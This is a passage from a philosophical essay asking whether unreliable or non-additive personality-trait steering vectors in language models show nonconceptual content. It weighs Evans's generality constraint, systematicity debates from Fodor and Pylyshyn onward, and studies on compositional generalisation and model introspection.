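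Whether this happens with personality traits is an open question, since the study covers single words and doesn't test steering. The activation at the word "warmth" probably reflects warmth as a topic, which differs from warmth as a way of writing. Opposites such as "warm" and "cold" also occur in similar sentences, so a context might shift both by similar amounts and leave the difference between them nearly intact. The same method could test this by measuring the shifts of opposite pairs.

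The building-block view could accommodate an orderly shift. If researchers could predict how a context shifts warmth and coldness from how it shifts other concepts, they could correct the vector for each context before adding it. The vector would no longer be fixed, but its effect would again be predictable. The style view explains the failures without such a correction, because it holds that a trait vector only adjusts what the context has set. Researchers could choose between the two views by steering the same prompts with fixed and corrected vectors, provided that they ask for prose and compare it with what the model writes unsteered.

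## Whether unreliable steering shows nonconceptual content

Trait vectors often weaken each other, and on some prompts they move the output the wrong way. Someone who knows Evans's generality constraint might conclude that the model has no concept of warmth or nervousness, only something cruder. The argument would go like this:

1. Representations with conceptual content recombine freely.
2. Trait vectors do not combine freely with one another, or keep their effect from prompt to prompt.
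3. So what trait vectors carry is not conceptual.

No one seems to have made this argument in print. It is a reconstruction that joins Evans's condition to the results of steering experiments.

Even if both premises are true, the argument has two gaps. First, it depends on the assumption that a vector's behaviour under steering reveals how the model's own representation of the trait behaves, which supporters of the method view deny. Second, something can fail to be conceptual without having nonconceptual content, because nonconceptual content must still represent something. Caffeine and alcohol both change how people talk, combine in messy ways and affect people differently, but neither has nonconceptual content, because neither represents anything. A trait vector is more likely to represent something, since directions of this kind can also help distinguish texts that show a feature from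 texts that don't, but the fact that a vector causes nervous prose doesn't establish that it represents nervousness.

### What Evans's condition requires

Evans's condition requires that someone who can think that the kettle is full and that the bath is hot can also think that the kettle is hot and that the bath is full. Many representations can't be recombined in this way. *Generalized generality and non-propositional attitudes* (Grzankowski, 2022) quotes Evans's example of how the brain works out where a sound comes from. To do this, the brain must represent the speed of sound and the distance between the ears, but we have no reason to expect that it can represent the speed of light or the distance between any other two things. Similarly, the philosopher Martin Davies imagined a creature that can detect a hawk diving on a beetle but not a beetle diving on a hawk.

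A warmth vector that worked only on the questions used to make it would be rather like Davies's creature, which can't represent the beetle as the attacker at all. Real trait vectors usually have some effect on new questions and under changed prompts, so their failures are a matter of degree.

Evans also meant the condition to apply to thinkers under ideal circumstances. As Grzankowski points out, a blow to the head may stop someone from forming a thought they could otherwise form. Strong steering can disrupt a model in a similar way. When Subbiah and colleagues added two vectors at their tuned strengths, the text often became incoherent. The fact that the traits were weak in that text is therefore poor evidence about what the model can combine when it is working normally.

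Philosophers disagree about how far recombination has to go, for example whether someone who can think that seven is prime and that Churchill is tall must also be able to think that Churchill is prime. Christopher Peacocke limits each concept to the things it can sensibly apply to, so on his account there is no such thought. Elisabeth Camp argues that there is, because we can draw conclusions from absurd sentences (if Churchill is prime, then something is both prime and a politician) and we rely on such conclusions when we interpret these sentences as metaphors. Grzankowski also sees no good reason to exclude these thoughts.

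This dispute doesn't excuse trait vectors that clash. Somber and humorous are both sensible descriptions of a text, so even on Peacocke's account a thinker who has both concepts can think of a eulogy as both. Writing such a eulogy is a different ability, and many people who can easily think of one would fail to write it. A steered model that fails to write text that is both somber and humorous is failing at the writing.

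*The generality of particular thought* (2010) objects to two arguments for a strong version of Evans's generality constraint and defends a weaker one. *Varieties of the generality constraint* shows that arguments go wrong when they invoke the constraint without specifying an interpretation. The argument about steering makes this mistake, because "freely" changes meaning between its premises. A concept recombines freely if the thinker can form the new thought at all, while trait vectors combine freely if each trait score rises as much when the vectors are added together as when each is used alone. Someone who finds it harder to think of a friend as nervous while thinking of her as warm still meets Evans's constraint, because they can still form the thought.

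### Pigeons and rough quantities

Jacob Beck's work on animals offers a closer precedent for partial failure. *The Generality Constraint and the Structure of Thought* (Beck, 2011) starts from the idea that mental states with conceptual content must be able to recombine. In a paper of the same title a year later, Beck argued that analogue magnitude states don't meet this requirement, even though they clearly represent quantities. These states are the rough sense of "how many" that people share with pigeons and many other animals.

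The accuracy of this sense depends on the ratio between the two quantities being compared. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pigeon can tell 20 pecks from 40 and 21 from 42, but not 20 from 21. It can then represent that 20 is fewer than 40 and that 21 is fewer than 42, but not that 20 is fewer than 21. If the parts of these representations recombined freely, the pigeon could represent all three.

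Like the pigeon's errors, steering failures are partial and depend on amounts. A vector may work at one coefficient and fail at another, or combine well with one trait and badly with another. But the ratio between two numbers predicts which comparisons the pigeon will get wrong, so it is reasonable to attribute these errors to the form in which the bird represents quantity. No comparable rule predicts which trait vectors will fail when combined. The best candidate so far, the cosine similarity between the vectors, is only a weak predictor. Another difference is that the pigeon uses its own sense of number when it pecks at keys, whereas a steered model responds to a change to its activations that someone else chose.

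One reply to Beck's argument is that the animals may have coarser concepts than ours. A pigeon might have no concept of exactly 20 but have a concept of roughly 20, which might recombine well with its other concepts. The apparent failure to recombine would then come from describing the pigeon's state in our terms.

The same could be true of trait vectors. Suppose the vector that researchers label "warm" actually captures a chatty, personal way of writing. It would combine badly with a formal style, and the researchers would report that warmth doesn't recombine. But a person can be both warm and formal, and the model may be able to represent this too. The label comes from the researchers' description of the trait, so we need to check what the vector captures before deciding that its content doesn't recombine.

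### Pet fish

Human concepts don't combine in a simple, additive way, so if a model's concepts don't either, that need not count against the model. Psychologists often use the example of a pet fish, which goes back to a 1981 paper by Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith. A guppy is a typical pet fish, but it isn't a very typical pet (people think of cats and dogs) or a very typical fish (they think of something more like a trout).

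Suppose people rate a guppy 30 out of 100 as an example of a pet, 40 as an example of a fish, and 95 as an example of a pet fish. No simple rule for combining the first two numbers, such as averaging them or taking the smaller one, gives the third. People seem to reach the third rating by using what they know about the world, such as that a pet fish has to fit in a tank.

The typical features that come with each concept don't combine simply here, but nobody infers from this that people lack the concepts of a pet and a fish. Anyone who has both concepts can think that a guppy is a pet, that it is a fish, and even that a trout is a pet, though that would be odd. Jerry Fodor, a philosopher who held that concepts must combine in a regular way, argued from cases like this that a concept can't be a set of typical features.

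A trait score is more like a typicality rating than a thought, because the judge who gives it has learned what warm or nervous texts are usually like. The typical text that is both warm and nervous may be an over-long apology from a kind host, which isn't very typical of either trait. So even a writer with good concepts of both traits might produce text whose scores don't add. The scores could show a large interaction term because the model has learned, as people have, how the two traits look together.

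### Nonconceptual states and nonconceptual contents

The argument's conclusion is also ambiguous. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonconceptual Mental Content*, Heck pointed out in 2000 that "nonconceptual" can describe either a state or its content. A state is nonconceptual if a creature can be in it without having the concepts needed to say what it represents. A content is nonconceptual if, unlike the content of a belief, it has no concepts among its parts. Someone who sees a shade they have no concept for is in a nonconceptual state, but their experience may still have the same kind of content as a belief.

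*Yes, We Can*, a post on a philosophy blog, accepts that the standard arguments for nonconceptual content show only that there are nonconceptual states, and then tries to argue from those states to nonconceptual content. José Luis Bermúdez has given one reason to think this is possible. If perception doesn't require concepts and belief does, something must explain the difference, and a difference in their contents is the natural explanation.

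So even if a model could write nervously without using a concept of nervousness, this alone would show only that it was in a nonconceptual state. To argue that the state's content is also nonconceptual, a supporter of the argument could turn to Heck's *Are There Different Kinds of Content?* (2007), which relies mainly on the generality constraint.

Heck distinguishes a weak form of the constraint from a strong one. A creature meets the weak form if the thoughts it can have follow the pattern Evans described. It meets the strong form only if its ability to think that a is F combines an ability to think of a with an ability to think of something as F, and these two abilities explain the pattern. Heck holds that only the strong form shows that beliefs have conceptual content. Steering experiments measure patterns in the model's output, so they bear at most on the weak form.

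Heck also uses cognitive maps, the mental maps that people and animals use to find their way, to describe nonconceptual content. A map of Boston has no single correct breakdown into separate statements, and moving one marker changes its relation to many other places. No map is the negation of another, and no map means "either this layout or that one". Beliefs can be negated and joined by "or", so Heck concludes that maps and beliefs have different kinds of content, and that visual experience is more like a map.

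Negation and "or" are also hard to express with steering vectors. Subtracting the nervous vector pushes the text toward the opposite of nervousness, something like calm, but a person who isn't nervous may instead be bored or furious. No simple operation on two vectors produces "warm or nervous" either. Adding them pushes the text toward both traits, and averaging them does the same more weakly.

This comparison makes a better case for nonconceptual content than unreliability does, because it would hold even if the vectors worked on every prompt. However, it applies only to what researchers can do by adding and subtracting vectors. The model itself can write that Ben wasn't nervous, or that he was either nervous or ill, so it must have some way of handling negation and "or" that the vectors don't show.

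Duhau (2009), in *Conceptuality and Generality*, criticises Heck's argument and describes it as resting on the claim that conceptual states meet Evans's constraint and perceptual states don't. Grzankowski accepts that thought has a structure that perception lacks, but denies that this structure must be in the content. Someone who can think about the kettle, think of things as hot, and combine the two already meets the constraint. If we say that belief and perception have different kinds of content, it becomes harder to explain how a person can believe exactly what they see. On this account, a model that couldn't combine two traits would lack an ability, but we would learn nothing from this about the content of its states.

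The conclusion may be true for reasons unrelated to steering. Robert Stalnaker identifies the content of any belief with the set of possible situations in which it would be true. Such a set doesn't have concepts as parts, so on his theory all content is nonconceptual, including that of the most sophisticated human beliefs.

Philosophers distinguish the states of a person, such as seeing a cup, from those of a system inside the person, such as an early stage of visual processing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these inner states may represent things for which the person has no concepts. Heck notes that even philosophers who think all conscious perception is conceptual can accept this. The activations at layer 20 of a language model look more like a stage of processing than a thought of the whole model. If so, calling their content nonconceptual would be a modest claim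 that leaves open whether the model as a whole has a concept of nervousness.

### Who is warm and who is nervous

Evans's condition is about applying a concept to different subjects. Someone who can think that the bath is hot, and can think about the kettle, must also be able to think that the kettle is hot. Experiments on mixtures of traits instead test whether two descriptions can apply to the same text. At best, adding a warmth vector to a nervousness vector produces text that is both warm and nervous. The sum can't represent that Ann is warm and Ben is nervous rather than the reverse.

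Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn raised this problem for neural networks in general in 1988. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (Goodale and Mascarenhas, 2026) explains it with the sentence "Ann introduced Bill to Claire". Anyone who understands this sentence also understands "Bill introduced Claire to Ann". A system that works with symbols could represent the first sentence as I(a, b, c), with one symbol for each person and one for introducing. It can then represent the second as I(b, c, a), because it already has the symbols and the rule for combining them. Fodor and Pylyshyn called this property systematicity and argued that nothing in the design of a neural network guarantees it.

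If a network simply adds the vectors for the parts of a sentence, it loses the information about who did what, because the order of addition makes no difference:

warm + Ann + nervous + Ben = nervous + Ann + warm + Ben

Paul Smolensky proposed a solution that uses both multiplication and addition. He first combines each item with its role using a tensor product, which multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other and arranges the results in a grid. He then adds the grids. If warm is (1, 0) and nervous is (0, 1), and Ann and Ben are also (1, 0) and (0, 1), the rows of the grid stand for the traits and the columns for the people.

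| What the network represents | Plain sum of the four vectors | Sum of the tensor products |
|---|---|---|
| Ann is warm and Ben is nervous | (2, 2) | rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) |
| Ann is nervous and Ben is warm | (2, 2) | rows (0, 1) and (1, 0) |

The plain sums are identical, but the grids differ. To find out what Ann is like, we multiply the grid by her vector. This gives (1, 0), or warm, in the first case and (0, 1), or nervous, in the second. However, the grid is much larger than the vectors. A trait vector and a person vector with 100 numbers each make a grid with 10,000.

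Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied in 1990 that this doesn't explain systematicity. When someone writes "Ann is warm" in symbols, the symbol for Ann is on the page, and a process can respond to it. They argued that Smolensky's network actually contains only the numbers in the grid, and that Ann's vector can't cause anything because it is only our way of describing them. They also pointed out that Smolensky could just as well have built a network that represents Ann as warm but can't represent Ben as warm, so he had shown that a network can be systematic, but not why minds have to be.

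The point about causes seems weaker than the one about explanation. If a later part of the network multiplies the grid by Ann's vector and acts on the result, then whatever the grid encodes about Ann has effects, even though no symbol for her is written anywhere. But someone still has to design or train the network to do this.

Ordinary steering has no equivalent of Smolensky's roles. Researchers typically add the same vector at every token while the model writes, so nothing ties nervousness to one character. This limit comes from the steering method. A transformer keeps a separate residual stream for each token, so it could store nervousness at Ben's name and warmth at Ann's, and use attention to retrieve each when needed.

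Researchers could test this much more directly than by mixing traits. They would give the model a short story about Ann and Ben that doesn't mention how they feel, and add the nervousness vector only at the tokens of Ben's name. They would then ask who is nervous, and repeat the test with Ann's name. If the model named whichever character had received the vector, and this held across many traits and names, the vectors would be carrying something that recombines in roughly Evans's sense. That could be true even if two trait vectors always interfered when added to the same token.

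### Whether the systematicity challenge still stands

In 2023, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni reported in *Nature* that they had met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge with an ordinary transformer and a special training procedure. They trained it on small invented languages in which some nonsense words stand for coloured discs and others for operations, such as repeating a disc three times. In each task, they gave the network a few examples from one language and a new phrase to interpret.

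Goodale and Mascarenhas tested the same network more widely and found that it often failed. They took the examples from one of the original tests, wrote 100 new phrases, and tried each with every assignment of words to colours. The network was right every time for 51 phrases and wrong every time for 25. For one phrase, its accuracy was 62% when the colour it had to generalise to was green but only 16% when it was yellow, although the choice of colour should make no difference. It could learn words that mean "repeat" for two to eight repetitions, the range it was trained on, but not for one or nine. When they trained a new network without rules of length four, it couldn't reliably handle four either.

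They also argue that success wouldn't have been enough. Suppose a language had only four sentences: a sees a, a sees b, b sees a, and b sees b. A network could learn all four as a list, without breaking any into parts. It would behave perfectly, but the list wouldn't explain why every speaker who knows one sentence knows the other three. This resembles Heck's distinction between a pattern of abilities and a structure that explains the pattern.

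Goodale and Mascarenhas conclude that current networks with generic designs neither behave systematically nor explain systematicity, but some of their evidence is narrower than that. Their experiments use one small transformer and variants of it, all trained very narrowly. They also cite GPT-4's score of 58% on Lake and Baroni's task, but GPT-4 came out in 2023, so its score is weak evidence about later models.

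Wold, Charpentier and Simon (2025), in *Systematic Generalization in Language Models Scales with Information Entropy*, had a more hopeful result about behaviour. They trained three ordinary types of network to carry out commands with two clauses, such as "run twice and jump". One verb never appeared in a certain clause during training but always appeared there in the test. They varied the mix of verbs in the other clause and measured the entropy of that mix, which is 0 when the verb is always the same and 3 bits when all eight verbs are equally common. The networks generalised better as the entropy rose, and this didn't depend on how many different examples they had seen.

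This makes sense because, if a verb always appears in the same context during training, a network can do well without learning to separate the two. It suggests that some failures of systematicity come from the training data rather than the design of neural networks. It doesn't answer the later paper by Goodale and Mascarenhas, who would say that better behaviour still leaves systematicity unexplained.

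A defender of neural networks could reply that symbols don't fully explain systematicity either. Goodale and Mascarenhas admit in a footnote that someone could build a symbolic system with an extra rule that allows only Ann to introduce people. They answer that symbolic systems are systematic by default, since making them unsystematic takes additional rules. But a network trained on varied language may also be systematic by default, if learning each sentence separately is harder than learning the parts. We need experiments to find out whether it is, but adding trait vectors isn't a suitable test, because a sum of traits lacks the kind of structure in dispute.

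### Showing nervousness and thinking about it

A person can be nervous, talking too fast and apologising too much, without thinking about nervousness. A small child can do this before having any concept of nerves, and a novelist can use the concept while calm. Trait scores measure only whether the text shows the trait, whereas Evans's condition applies to thoughts such as "I am nervous" and "Ben is nervous".

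A model steered toward nervousness therefore needn't judge that it is nervous. Feng and colleagues scored behaviour in everyday situations, while Hoppe and colleagues scored self-descriptions, and a vector could raise one score without raising the other. Sun and Zhang's forgiveness vector even had opposite effects on two ways of showing the same trait, making a model talk more forgivingly but choose less forgivingly.

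There is also a little evidence about applying a trait to others. Sun and Zhang's vector for expecting altruism changed a model's predictions about another player more than their ordinary altruism vector did. Acting generously and expecting generosity seem to depend on partly different directions, at least in that model. This doesn't show that the model lacks a single representation of altruism that serves both purposes, although we might expect the two vectors to work about equally well if it had one. People use the same concept for both, and they can still become more generous without expecting more of strangers.

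A better test would compare how the same nervousness vector affects the way the model writes, whether it says that it is nervous, and how nervous it rates strangers in short descriptions. More nervousness in all three wouldn't be enough, because steering may make the model rate everyone as more nervous. The researchers would also have to remove the direction from the model's activations and see whether it could still tell nervous strangers from calm ones. If it couldn't, and its other judgments were unharmed, that would show that the direction helps the model apply the notion of nervousness to other people as well as write in a nervous tone.

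### Whether models notice an added concept

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether a model can report a vector added to its activations. He made vectors for concepts, for example by comparing activations on text in capital letters with activations on the same text in ordinary type. He then told the model that researchers might plant a thought in its activations, added a vector on some trials, and asked whether it noticed anything. In a successful trial with the capital-letters vector, the model reported noticing something related to loudness or shouting.

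The vector could produce this answer by itself, because a vector for bread makes a model more likely to mention bread whether or not it has detected anything. Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model reported detecting a thought before it named the concept, and he checked how often it reported one when he had added no vector. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the study, succeeded on about 20% of trials at the most favourable layer and strength. The model tended to miss weaker vectors, and stronger ones made its answers confused.

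These successes suggest that a vector can sometimes lead the model to report its own state, beyond just colouring the text. Such a report is closer to a judgment such as "I am nervous". But most of his vectors were for topics and words, and a model that can name "bread" may not be able to name its own nervousness. Naming a concept is also not enough to meet Evans's condition, which requires the model to be able to use the same concept in thoughts about other things.

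Failures to report a trait are harder to interpret. People are often bad at saying what is influencing them, and someone who doesn't realise that they sound nervous may still have the concept of nervousness. If a model shows a trait but doesn't report it, the most likely explanation is that it has limited access to its own activations. This is compatible with any account of what those activations represent.

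### Sliders that add perfectly

If interference showed that trait vectors carry nothing conceptual, we might expect perfect additivity to show that they carry concepts. A photo editor is a simple counterexample. Let p be the brightness of a pixel. The contrast slider multiplies it by c, and the brightness slider then adds b, so the result with both is cp + b. The interaction term from the beginning is

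I = (cp + b) − cp − (p + b) + p = 0

In a photo editor, the effects of the brightness and contrast sliders add exactly on every pixel of every photo, except pixels already at the limit of the scale. The sliders are more reliable than any trait vector, yet the editor has no concept of brightness or contrast.

Applying the brightness slider first is enough to remove the additivity. The result is then c(p + b), and the interaction term becomes (c − 1)b, which is 10 points when c = 1.5 and b = 20. The order of the sliders does not affect whether the program has a concept of brightness.

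The same is true of language models. If a trait score depended linearly on the residual stream, even two random vectors that represent nothing would have additive effects. Additivity would therefore be evidence about how scores depend on activations. It would let a developer set the strength of each trait separately, and it would support the building-block view as a claim about control.

Asking the model about nervousness in words would be a more informative test of whether it has the concept than checking whether its steering vectors add. If it can describe a nervous Ben and a calm Ann, swap them on request, and work out that Ben may not want to give the speech, it is recombining the notion much as Evans had in mind. Fodor and Pylyshyn would still want to know what explains this behaviour. Vector addition is a poor test because a model could do all of this even if its nervousness vector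 interfered with every other vector in the set, and a set of sliders could add perfectly without having any of these abilities.
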